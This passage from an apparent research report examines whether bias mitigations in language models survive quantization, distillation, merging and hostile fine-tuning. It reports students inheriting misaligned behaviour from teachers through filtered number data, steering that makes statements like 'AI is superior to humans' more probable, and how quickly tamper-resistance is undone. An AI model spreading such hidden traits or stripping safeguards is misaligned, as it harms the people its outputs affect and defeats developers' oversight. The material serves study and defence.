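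Other models judged whether each answer rebutted the stereotype, by challenging, correcting or declining it, or endorsed it. At full precision, Qwen rebutted it in 85.6% of answers and Gemma in 63.4%. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, these shares changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 points. The lowest-precision versions did much worse:

| Version | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change in endorsements, first judge | Change in endorsements, second judge |
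|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | +5.0 |
| Bonsai, from Qwen | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | +17.4 |

Only the 1-bit model endorsed stereotypes much more often according to both judges. The two compressed Qwen versions merely repeated the opening in 26% and 53% of their answers. Ferrara counted these echoes separately because one judge had labelled some of them as endorsements, even though the model was only repeating a sentence from the test. The absolute rates are doubtful. In a sample of 80 answers, weighted to match the full results, a human found rebuttals in 47% and the first judge found them in 76%. The changes between versions are more reliable because the same judge rated both versions.

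The 1-bit model and Gemma lost different behaviours. The 1-bit model declined to continue the articles in only 2.9% of answers, down from 26.1%, but still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. Gemma declined about as often as before but wrote far fewer corrections. A standard refusal test would have missed the change in the 1-bit model because it doesn't include requests to continue an article.

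### How the test format affects the result

These studies seem to disagree about whether quantization makes models more stereotyped, but their tests gave the models different choices. Rath and Maliakkal had models write the letter of an answer, and at 16 bits the models usually chose "unknown". Quantization could therefore change many cautious answers, and a small shift in probability between letters was enough to change them.

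Hua and colleagues instead calculated how probable each model found the full text of every option. For an option with l word fragments, whose probabilities are p₁ to p_l, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_l)^(1/l)

and the option with the highest score counts as the answer. On BBQ, this gave "unknown" a probability near zero even before compression. The models were in effect choosing between two people, so the test couldn't detect a loss of caution. It could detect switches from one person to the other, and these go in both directions.

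Ferrara's test had no "unknown" option, so a cautious model had to object in its own words while following an instruction to continue the article. Ferrara also gave the same models 150 BBQ questions, which allows a cleaner comparison of formats. Gemma's accuracy on them rose from 98.7% to 100% at 2.22 bits, even though its rebuttal rate in the articles had fallen by 27.6 points. A good multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show that a compressed model will handle open-ended requests well. Stable open-ended text also doesn't rule out the smaller changes that Rath and Maliakkal found at 4 bits, which would affect only about three to eight questions in a set of 150.

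The format can't fully explain the difference in results, because the studies also used different models and amounts of compression. Ferrara measured file sizes and found that versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, since they keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A plain 3-bit model with groups of 64 weights takes about 3.5 bits per weight if each group also stores a 16-bit step and a 16-bit starting value (3 + 32/64). Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models probably fall near this figure, and Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the two studies may not conflict.

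An upstream developer can reduce the risk by publishing its own quantized versions, since many users would otherwise download someone else's. It should test the exact files it publishes, because different quantization methods at the same number of bits can change different answers. The evidence favours 8 bits where the hardware allows it. At 4 bits, the developer should compare BBQ answers with the original model's item by item. Below 4 measured bits, it should also run an open-ended test that counts rebuttals, endorsements and echoes.

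### Distillation through visible and hidden signals

A student model most obviously picks up its teacher's biases from what the teacher writes. Rath and Maliakkal summarise earlier research which found that biased teachers pass their biases on, while unbiased teachers can make students less biased, though sometimes also less capable. Rath and Maliakkal also point out that nobody has studied distillation from a quantized teacher that has picked up new biases.

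Filtering stereotypes out of the teacher's text may not stop the student from learning them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the result. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect. The researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

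More serious traits passed on the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of control students. A student trained instead on correct solutions to school maths problems, with any that showed signs of misalignment removed, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for controls.

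A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why this can happen. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and suppose that learning the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount ε in the direction Δ. For any input, let J describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with a step size of η, its weights move by

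δ = η × Jᵀ(εJΔ)

and the overlap between this move and the teacher's original change is

δ · Δ = ηε × ‖JΔ‖²

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait or, in rare cases, at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

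The argument applies to any small change in the teacher, including a mitigation. A student that starts from the unmitigated version of a model might therefore acquire part of the mitigation by training on the mitigated version's answers to arithmetic questions. None of the experiments described here tested this.

### Whether the models must share a starting point

In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, number sequences passed preferences between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest that the link between "owl" and particular numbers comes from meaningless quirks in a model's weights, so only a student with the same quirks can pick up the preference. To test this, they added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The noise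 should have weakened the link if it depended on meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested transfer between models under more favorable conditions. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each produced 40,000 number sequences while prompted to love owls. Each student model then trained on the 10,000 sequences from one teacher that best matched an owl prompt, as measured by the student's own probabilities. Students named the owl in 7% to 29% of answers when their teacher was the same model, but in only 0.8% to 2.1% when it was a different one.

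Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion in October. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which allowed them to vary the starting weights and training data separately. They measured how much the probability of a target animal rose after training on the teacher's numbers, and counted the students that scored above every control student:

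| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

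Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control, so transfer can occur without a shared starting point, though sharing one makes a very large difference. The two sides of the dispute disagree less than they appear to, since a rise of one or two points among a minority of students would be hard to see in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after such long training that the students became worse at ordinary language.

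The gap between same-model and cross-model transfer largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including some between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Much of this signal was in plain view in the probabilities for animal names. In a related test, removing those names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from a smaller to a larger Pythia model. Companies often train small models on a larger model's probabilities. A teacher that rarely writes a stereotype may still give it a raised probability, and the student would be trained on that probability at every step.

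### From favourite animals to social bias

Most of this evidence concerns toy preferences, but some experiments come closer to the conditions in which a social bias might spread. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences instead of numbers. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. A student trained on these chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano.

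Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, passed whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", from a teacher model to a student. They added a fixed direction to the teacher's internal signals while it wrote numbers, then trained the student on those numbers. The statements became more probable in the student but remained unlikely. This result is relevant to bias because a stereotype is also a statement about a group, but a small rise in the probability of one sentence doesn't show that the student would treat anyone differently.

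The experiment closest to social bias tested preferences between portraits. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to prefer portraits with one of five features: eyewear, a beard, headwear, an open mouth or a lot of hair. The teachers then counted shapes in unrelated pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these numbers chose portraits with the teacher's preferred feature 1.3 to 3.5 points more often than control students did, though most of the confidence intervals included zero. Beards and headwear are more common in some genders and religions than others, so such a preference could disadvantage a group. The study didn't test this or any preference by race or gender, and it only used students that started from the same model as their teacher.

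None of these experiments gave a teacher model a stereotype about a social group and then measured whether the student stereotyped more. The misalignment results make such a transfer plausible, because harmful behaviour passed to the student through data with no visible trace of it. They don't indicate how strong the transfer would be, and even animal preferences transfer much more strongly in some cases than in others, for reasons nobody fully understands.

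To test this directly, a developer could fine-tune a teacher to give stereotyped BBQ answers, have it solve maths problems, remove anything that mentions people, and train a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. A control student would train on solutions from the unmodified model. Detecting effects as small as those for faces would take many questions. If the two students differ on 10% of answers, a 95% margin of error of one percentage point requires about 3,800 questions. The developer should repeat the test with a student from another model family. It should also reverse the roles, with a mitigated teacher and an unmitigated student, to find out whether a mitigation can spread this way.

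Until someone runs such tests, developers should worry most about distilling a model into a copy that shares its starting weights, as companies may do when they train a new version on an old version's answers. Strong hidden transfer is less likely in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B because its teacher and student come from different companies, so stereotypes in the teacher's text and in the student's own pretraining matter more there. In either case, the developer should test the finished student for bias, because checking the training text can't rule out a hidden signal.

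Liu and colleagues also tested a way to block transfer during training. They measured how far the student had drifted towards a known trait, a quantity they call δc, and added a penalty whenever the drift left an allowed range from τ_low to τ_high:

λ × [max(0, δc − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δc)²]

In a Qwen model, this method reduced the share of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. In Llama, accuracy fell by about 4 points in the animal experiments. The method might work for a particular stereotype, but the developer has to know which trait to measure, and a teacher may have biases nobody thought to look for.

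### Merging models

There is more theory than measurement on how merging affects mitigations. Suppose a mitigation raised a weight from 0.030 to 0.033, and someone averages the mitigated model with a related model that lacks the mitigation and still has the weight at 0.030. The merged weight is 0.0315, which keeps half of the correction. If both models were instead fine-tuned from the mitigated base model, and fine-tuning didn't change this weight in either, the average is still 0.033. This suggests that a mitigation survives better when every model in the merge has it. But outputs don't change in proportion to weights, so half the correction could have much more or much less than half the effect.

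Merging techniques could also remove a bias. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning a copy of a model to be biased and then subtracting the change:

θ_debiased = θ_original − α × (θ_biased − θ_original)

θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α sets how much to subtract. If biased training raises a weight from 0.030 to 0.034 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.028. The survey says this removes stereotyping without harming the model's core language skills, which is a strong claim given how often other mitigations have had side effects. The difference between the two models contains everything the biased copy learned, including its style and subject matter, so subtracting it can remove more than the bias.

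*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that combining models without knowing their data or biases can amplify undesirable behaviour. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) cites a finding that merging two models trained to be safe could produce a less safe model. Neither is a measurement of social bias.

The closest measured evidence is the earlier experiment with debiasing weights, which still worked when researchers moved them from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. This shows that a correction can transfer between closely related models, but the experiment didn't test averaging a mitigated model with several models made by other people, which is how many public merges are made. A developer could test this by merging the mitigated model with a few popular derivatives of the same base, repeating the merges with the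 model from just before the mitigation, and comparing the two sets of merged models' BBQ answers item by item.

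## Judging what can be guaranteed against deliberate bias

Testing a few typical derivatives shows how a mitigation fares when people modify a model for ordinary reasons. It shows much less about what a hostile developer could do, since they can keep trying modifications until one produces the bias they want. To rule that out, the upstream developer would need a guarantee covering every possible derivative. Researchers have looked for such guarantees since at least 2013, mostly in a simpler setting than a released language model, and their results show fairly precisely what is possible.

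### Hiding the group from the vendor

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, divided the work of building a fair classifier between two parties. An impartial party, such as a regulator, converts each person's record into a new representation that hides the person's group but keeps as much other information as possible. A vendor then builds a classifier that may use only this representation. The team hoped the representation would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", whatever the vendor wanted to predict.

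Their method places a number of prototypes, or typical people, among the records. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with nearer prototypes getting higher probabilities. Training minimises

A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

L_z is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over the prototypes. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original records, and L_y is the error on a known prediction task. The three A's set how much each term counts.

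Suppose there are two prototypes, and men and women both have an average probability of 0.6 of belonging to the first and 0.4 of belonging to the second. If the vendor gives the first prototype a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0.2, the average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for both groups. The two groups' averages would also be equal under any other scores, so even a hostile vendor can't give one group a higher average score.

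Others developed the idea further. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) offers guarantees when the data user sees only cleaned data. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues used adversarial training to prepare data for third parties whose aims the data's owner doesn't know.

### Changing the applicants

The guarantee in the two-prototype example depends on who applies. If the vendor advertises a different job, the men who apply might belong to the first prototype with an average probability of 0.8 and the women with 0.5. With the same scores, the averages would become 0.76 for men and 0.55 for women, although neither the representation nor the classifier has changed.

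Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can avoid this problem. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, then however people are divided into two groups, it must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. The classifier accepts at least one person, say in group A. If it rejects anyone in group B, those two are the pair. If it accepts everyone in group B, then the people it rejects must all be in group A, and any of them can form a pair with anyone in group B.

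An applicant pool could consist of two equal groups, one whose members all have the same record as one member of the pair, and one whose members all have the same record as the other. The classifier would accept everyone from one group and nobody from the other, which is the largest possible violation of demographic parity. Only a classifier that treats everyone the same avoids this, so any representation that lets a vendor tell applicants apart will be unfair for some pool.

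A real pool would rarely be so extreme, but applicants do differ between universities, programmes and years, as Lechner and colleagues point out. An upstream developer can't know all of these populations in advance.

### Using one job's rule for another

A second result applies even when the population never changes. Suppose one representation is used for two different tasks, and the share of people who qualify differs between the groups on at least one of them. Lechner and colleagues prove that the representation can't both allow a perfectly accurate classifier for each task and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both. There are trivial exceptions, such as when the people who qualify for the second task are exactly those who don't qualify for the first.

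The conflict arises because a representation that allows perfect accuracy on the second job must contain enough information to work out who qualifies for it. A hostile developer can then use the second job's rule to fill the first job. Suppose groups A and D have four people each:

| Person | Qualified for job 1 | Qualified for job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | No | Yes |
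| A4 | No | No |
| D1 | Yes | Yes |
| D2 | Yes | No |
| D3 | No | No |
| D4 | No | No |

Lechner and colleagues measure violations of equalized odds with

gap = ½ × |FNR_A − FNR_D| + ½ × |FPR_A − FPR_D|

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. If a firm fills job 1 with job 2's rule, it accepts both qualified people in A but only one of the two in D, so the FNR is 0 in A and 0.5 in D. It also accepts one of the two unqualified people in A and neither of the two in D, so the FPR is 0.5 in A and 0 in D. The gap is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5.

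Job 2's rule may be legitimate for job 2. Job 1 doesn't look problematic either, since half of each group qualifies for it. The reverse substitution, using job 1's rule to fill job 2, is also unfair because it gives a gap of 1/3.

The impartial party could prevent the abuse by removing whatever distinguishes A3 from A4 and D1 from D2, but then nobody could fill job 2 accurately. The impartial party therefore has to decide which tasks the representation should support. This is a serious problem for developers of base models, because people use these models for tasks the developers never thought of.

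### Guarantees for a known population

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, studied what remains possible if the population stays the same. Their guarantees depend on two numbers. The first, α, measures how much the representation reveals about a person's group. Suppose it reduces each job application to one of three codes:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
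| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 35% | 25% |

α is half the sum of the differences, or (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. To favour men as much as possible, a hostile firm would accept only people with code 1, which is 50% of the men and 40% of the women. No classifier built on these codes can produce a demographic parity gap larger than α, or 10 percentage points here.

However, a small α doesn't guarantee equalized odds. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and half of each group has code 1 and the rest have code 2. Then α is 0. But if all the qualified men have code 1 and all the qualified women have code 2, a firm that hires only people with code 1 will hire every qualified man and no qualified woman. It will also hire all the unqualified women, so demographic parity holds even though the equalized odds gap is 1, the maximum.

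This can happen because the code on its own contains no information about who is qualified. Shen and colleagues therefore use a second number, β, which is 0 if the representation predicts the correct decision perfectly and 1 if it can't predict it at all. They prove that when α and β are both 0, every classifier is fair on all seven measures they consider, including demographic parity and equalized odds. When α and β are small, the possible unfairness is also small, with limits that grow in proportion to both numbers. In their experiments on tabular and image data, predictions also became fairer on tasks the team hadn't known about when training the representation.

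These results are consistent with those of Lechner and colleagues. Both α and β can be 0 only if the same share of each group is qualified, the case the two-task theorem leaves out. In the example with eight people, a representation precise enough for both jobs has an α of 0.5, so it offers little protection.

The guarantee is also weak when few people qualify. For a task that the representation predicts perfectly, the gap in true positive rates can be at most

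α / q

where q is the share of people who are qualified, in whichever group has the larger share. The two groups' distributions can differ by at most α among the qualified, and dividing by q turns this into a share of the qualified people. If α is 0.05 and half of the applicants are qualified, the gap can't exceed 10 percentage points. If only 5% are qualified, the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all.

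### When the developer has the weights

All of these guarantees assume that the downstream developer sees only the representation. Someone who downloads a language model also has the weights and usually the original applications.

The firm can freeze the model and train a classifier on its internal signals, which is the setting Lechner and colleagues study. But it can also retrain the model itself, so the worst derivative it could make is at least as biased as the worst classifier on the frozen model. The impossibility results still apply to downloadable models, but the guarantees from Shen and colleagues no longer do, because fine-tuning can change α and β.

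A firm can defeat a fixed representation by adding a little information. Lechner and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features. Each feature is harmless alone, because it splits the qualified and unqualified members of both groups exactly in half. But the two features match for everyone in group A and differ for everyone in group D, so a classifier that uses both can accept all of A and reject all of D. Lechner and colleagues also prove that an extra feature can never reduce the worst unfairness that a hostile developer can achieve.

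The extra information is often easy to get. Shen and colleagues describe how a data user might link representations to loan records by name, email address or social security number. A hostile firm could use the same link to look up a person's gender.

A firm that wants to reject women doesn't need a language model, since it can sort applications by first name in a spreadsheet. A mitigation in the weights is therefore almost no obstacle to deliberate discrimination in decisions like these. It could matter more for someone who wants to produce large amounts of prejudiced text, because that person does need the model. How much it matters then depends mainly on how much effort it takes to retrain the model.

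### Models retrained to take a side

The best-documented examples involve political slant, which is not the same as social bias but shows how cheaply someone can change the views a model expresses. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes RightWingGPT, which Rozado made from a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. He trained it on 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers on political subjects, and enlarged the set by using another model to rephrase the questions. Computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing but not the work of preparing the answers by hand.

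RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that were not part of its training data, while ChatGPT's answers were left of centre on 14 of 15 tests. Rozado didn't measure whether RightWingGPT also treated social groups differently. Three later models, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned left, right and towards the centre respectively. Each was fine-tuned on about 14,000 to 34,000 snippets of text, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data.

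Rozado made these models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent the change. Open models are at least as easy to alter. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes using parameter-efficient fine-tuning on Llama and Mistral. The researchers gave each model questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and trained it towards one side and away from the other.

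GPT-4chan is an example closer to social bias. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. He then had bots post the model's output on the board and put the weights on Hugging Face, which later disabled downloads.

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity said it was removing bias. It said it had used about 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering roughly 300 censored topics, and that the model reasoned as well as the original.

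Perplexity used much the same method as Rozado and Kilcher. It chose the answers it preferred and trained a model to give them. Many people would call R1 1776 a correction and GPT-4chan an abuse, but the difference is in the training data and the purpose, not the method. A defence that stopped anyone from changing a model's attitudes would have blocked all three projects.

### Slanted models from unremarkable data

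When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, screening customers' data for prejudice may not be enough to prevent bias, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about subjects such as economics, music and food safety. In the economics sets, the answers leaned left or right but were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation.

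The opinions in the models' answers shifted on many unrelated subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. When asked about Black people, the model trained on right-leaning economics attributed the remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, not ongoing discrimination. A more conversational version answered a leading question about race and IQ by attributing most of the gap in scores to genetics. Accuracy on a standard maths test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so an ordinary quality check wouldn't have revealed the change.

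To measure how extreme the answers were, the team used two sets of 85 prompts, one designed to draw out hard-right views and one for hard-left views. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

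The model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on both sets, by almost the same amount. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made it generally more likely to go along with leading questions, as well as shifting its politics. Both changes are bad for a developer trying to preserve a mitigation.

Graham and colleagues also found that putting training examples in a prompt shifted the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. The prompts contained only five examples, while fine-tuning used up to 200, so the number of examples may explain part of the difference.

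If harmless-looking data can produce a prejudiced model, the company needs to test the finished model as well as the data. It could test every customer's modified model for bias before making it available, using questions about groups that the customer's data never mentions. The company can do this only while it keeps the weights to itself. Testing also wouldn't stop a customer from asking a fair model for a fact about each applicant and then applying a discriminatory rule to the answers.

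### Training a model to resist changes

Some developers try to make a model's weights resistant to tampering, for instance by simulating hostile fine-tuning during training and teaching the model to withstand it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

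*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that the inventors of a defence often report much more resistance to modification than outside testers later find. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of both.

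Most of this research concerns dangerous knowledge and harmful requests, and nobody seems to have tested a defence designed to preserve a mitigation against stereotypes. A defence that makes hostile changes harder could also make well-meaning corrections harder, which is a reason to be cautious about building one. For example, a firm may need to correct an upstream developer's mitigation that makes the model refuse ordinary questions about religion.

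### Leaving material out of pretraining

The most durable results so far come from models that never learned the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous areas of biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, 8.4% of the pretraining set. In a more selective version, they used a classifier in the final stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

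The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model at intervals during pretraining to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. This is the basic unlearning method, applied much earlier than usual. They used medical knowledge as a harmless test case. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

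There are several reasons to doubt that the same approach would work for stereotypes. One is that stereotypes are so common. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents it should remove. If a dangerous technique appears in 1,000 documents, 10 will remain, which may be too few for a model to learn from, but if a stereotype appears in 10 million, 100,000 will remain.

Many stereotypes also come from word patterns across the whole corpus, not from particular documents. Deleting every sentence that associates nurses with women would remove most of what the model could learn about nurses.

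Reteaching a stereotype is also much easier than restoring scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the main obstacle to undoing their filtering, since the biology datasets and tests they relied on reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Anyone can write a few hundred sentences that insult a group, and in experiments by Graham and colleagues, training on even 200 polite answers about economics changed what a model said about race. An attacker may not need to train the model at all. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and a stereotype is short enough to put there too.

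The closest direct evidence is also discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these models weren't consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require it. Casper and colleagues draw the same distinction in their review of the field. Judging someone by a stereotype is also a general tendency, so it would probably behave more like toxicity than like knowledge of virology, though none of these experiments measured it.

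Removing stereotypes completely might even make a model less fair. O'Brien and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model that had never encountered the claim that women are bad at maths might be worse at recognising and rebutting it when a user made it.

Filtering also affects how much a model learns about the groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in those reports. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented in the data, probably because insults and ordinary discussion of a group often use the same words.

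More selective methods may avoid some of this damage. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) looks for possible stereotypes in text that refers to a social group, assesses their strength, and removes only the strongest. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) suggests keeping fewer of the texts that portray a group negatively, so that the group's share of negative texts is closer to that of other groups. Like word swapping, both methods would miss prejudice in text that never mentions a group.

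These methods could still give a base model weaker stereotypes, which would help downstream developers whose own data are reasonably fair. To test whether the methods also make stereotypes harder to restore, a developer could restart from a late checkpoint, as Biderman and colleagues did with Pythia, instead of repeating the whole pretraining run. The developer could train one copy on filtered or rebalanced text and another on the original text, then fine-tune both on increasing numbers of stereotyped examples and measure how many it takes for each copy to reach a given number of stereotyped answers on BBQ. If the original copy takes 50 and the filtered one 100, filtering has doubled the number of examples an attacker must write, but someone could still write 100 in an afternoon.

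## Licences, documentation and legal responsibility for derivatives

An upstream developer that can't stop others from undoing a mitigation can still attach licence terms and documentation to the model, and can sometimes control who gets access to it. If a derivative discriminates anyway, legal responsibility in both the EU and the US usually falls on the organisation that builds or uses the biased tool, and rarely on the one that released the base model.

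### Licence terms on discrimination

Some developers publish weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model except for listed purposes. The best-known family of such licences is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses). The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids any use that is "intended to or has the effect of discriminating against individuals or groups" based on legally protected characteristics. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in the provision of employment", credit, housing and other essential services.

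The RAIL wording covers effects as well as intentions, so it applies to a firm that was aiming for accuracy but whose hiring tool ends up rejecting women. Meta's wording covers that firm only if "discrimination" includes unintended effects, which a court might have to decide.

The terms of both licences are meant to carry over to derivatives. Anyone who distributes a derivative of a RAIL model must include the use restrictions in their own licence, and the definition of a derivative covers models distilled from the original's outputs. Anyone who shares a Llama derivative must pass on a copy of Meta's agreement, which incorporates the policy.

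*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that almost all licences with use restrictions address discrimination. However, many popular models have no use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi among the families released under ordinary open-source licences. Qwen is the most common starting point for public derivatives, so a large share of those derivatives inherit no discrimination clause.

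### Whether derivatives keep the terms

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face and found that licences usually drift from restrictive to permissive between a model and its derivatives. Google's Gemma terms, which the study quotes, required anyone who shared a derivative to include the agreement, so some of these changes probably breached the original terms.

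Licence obligations are lost most often when someone builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software repositories kept the obligations of the use-restricted licences on their models. The figure was 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require derivatives to carry the same terms and have been familiar to programmers for decades. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 licence chains linking datasets, models and applications. In 91,067 (39%), an upstream component had an unknown licence but the downstream product had a definite one.

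These studies compare licence labels and don't measure how firms behave. A firm might drop the discrimination clause and still treat applicants fairly, or keep it and discriminate anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how often people break these clauses, which would be hard because most hiring tools run on private servers.

A developer that discovers a breach can terminate the licence and ask a hosting site to remove the derivative. Hosts sometimes rely on licence terms. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face cited a section of the underlying project's licence when it explained a takedown involving models related to Xi Jinping. But in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable, partly because copyright may not protect a model's weights. *Don't Trust the Label*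 advises rights holders who need compliance to add separate contracts or restrict access.

### Model cards and lineage records

Documentation can help downstream developers who want a fair model, or who would avoid a biased one if that were easy. The usual format is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short document describing a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups. For a model with a built-in mitigation, the card should name the groups and the standard of fairness, and give the results for every trial derivative and compressed copy.

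A card for the base model becomes less informative with each modification. A lineage record fixes this by listing every change and the tests that someone ran afterwards. For a hiring tool, it might look like this:

| Version | Made by | Change | Bias tests after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Upstream developer | Preference training against stereotypes | All nine BBQ categories |
| Friendlier assistant | A hobbyist | LoRA on 20,000 conversations | None |
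| 4-bit copy | Another uploader | Quantization | None |
| Hiring tool | An employer | LoRA on past hiring decisions | Selection rates by gender |

The employer in this example can't rely on the base model's BBQ results, because two people changed the model without repeating the test. The employer also has no information about bias by race, age or disability in the finished tool. Each entry should identify the exact parent file, for instance by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

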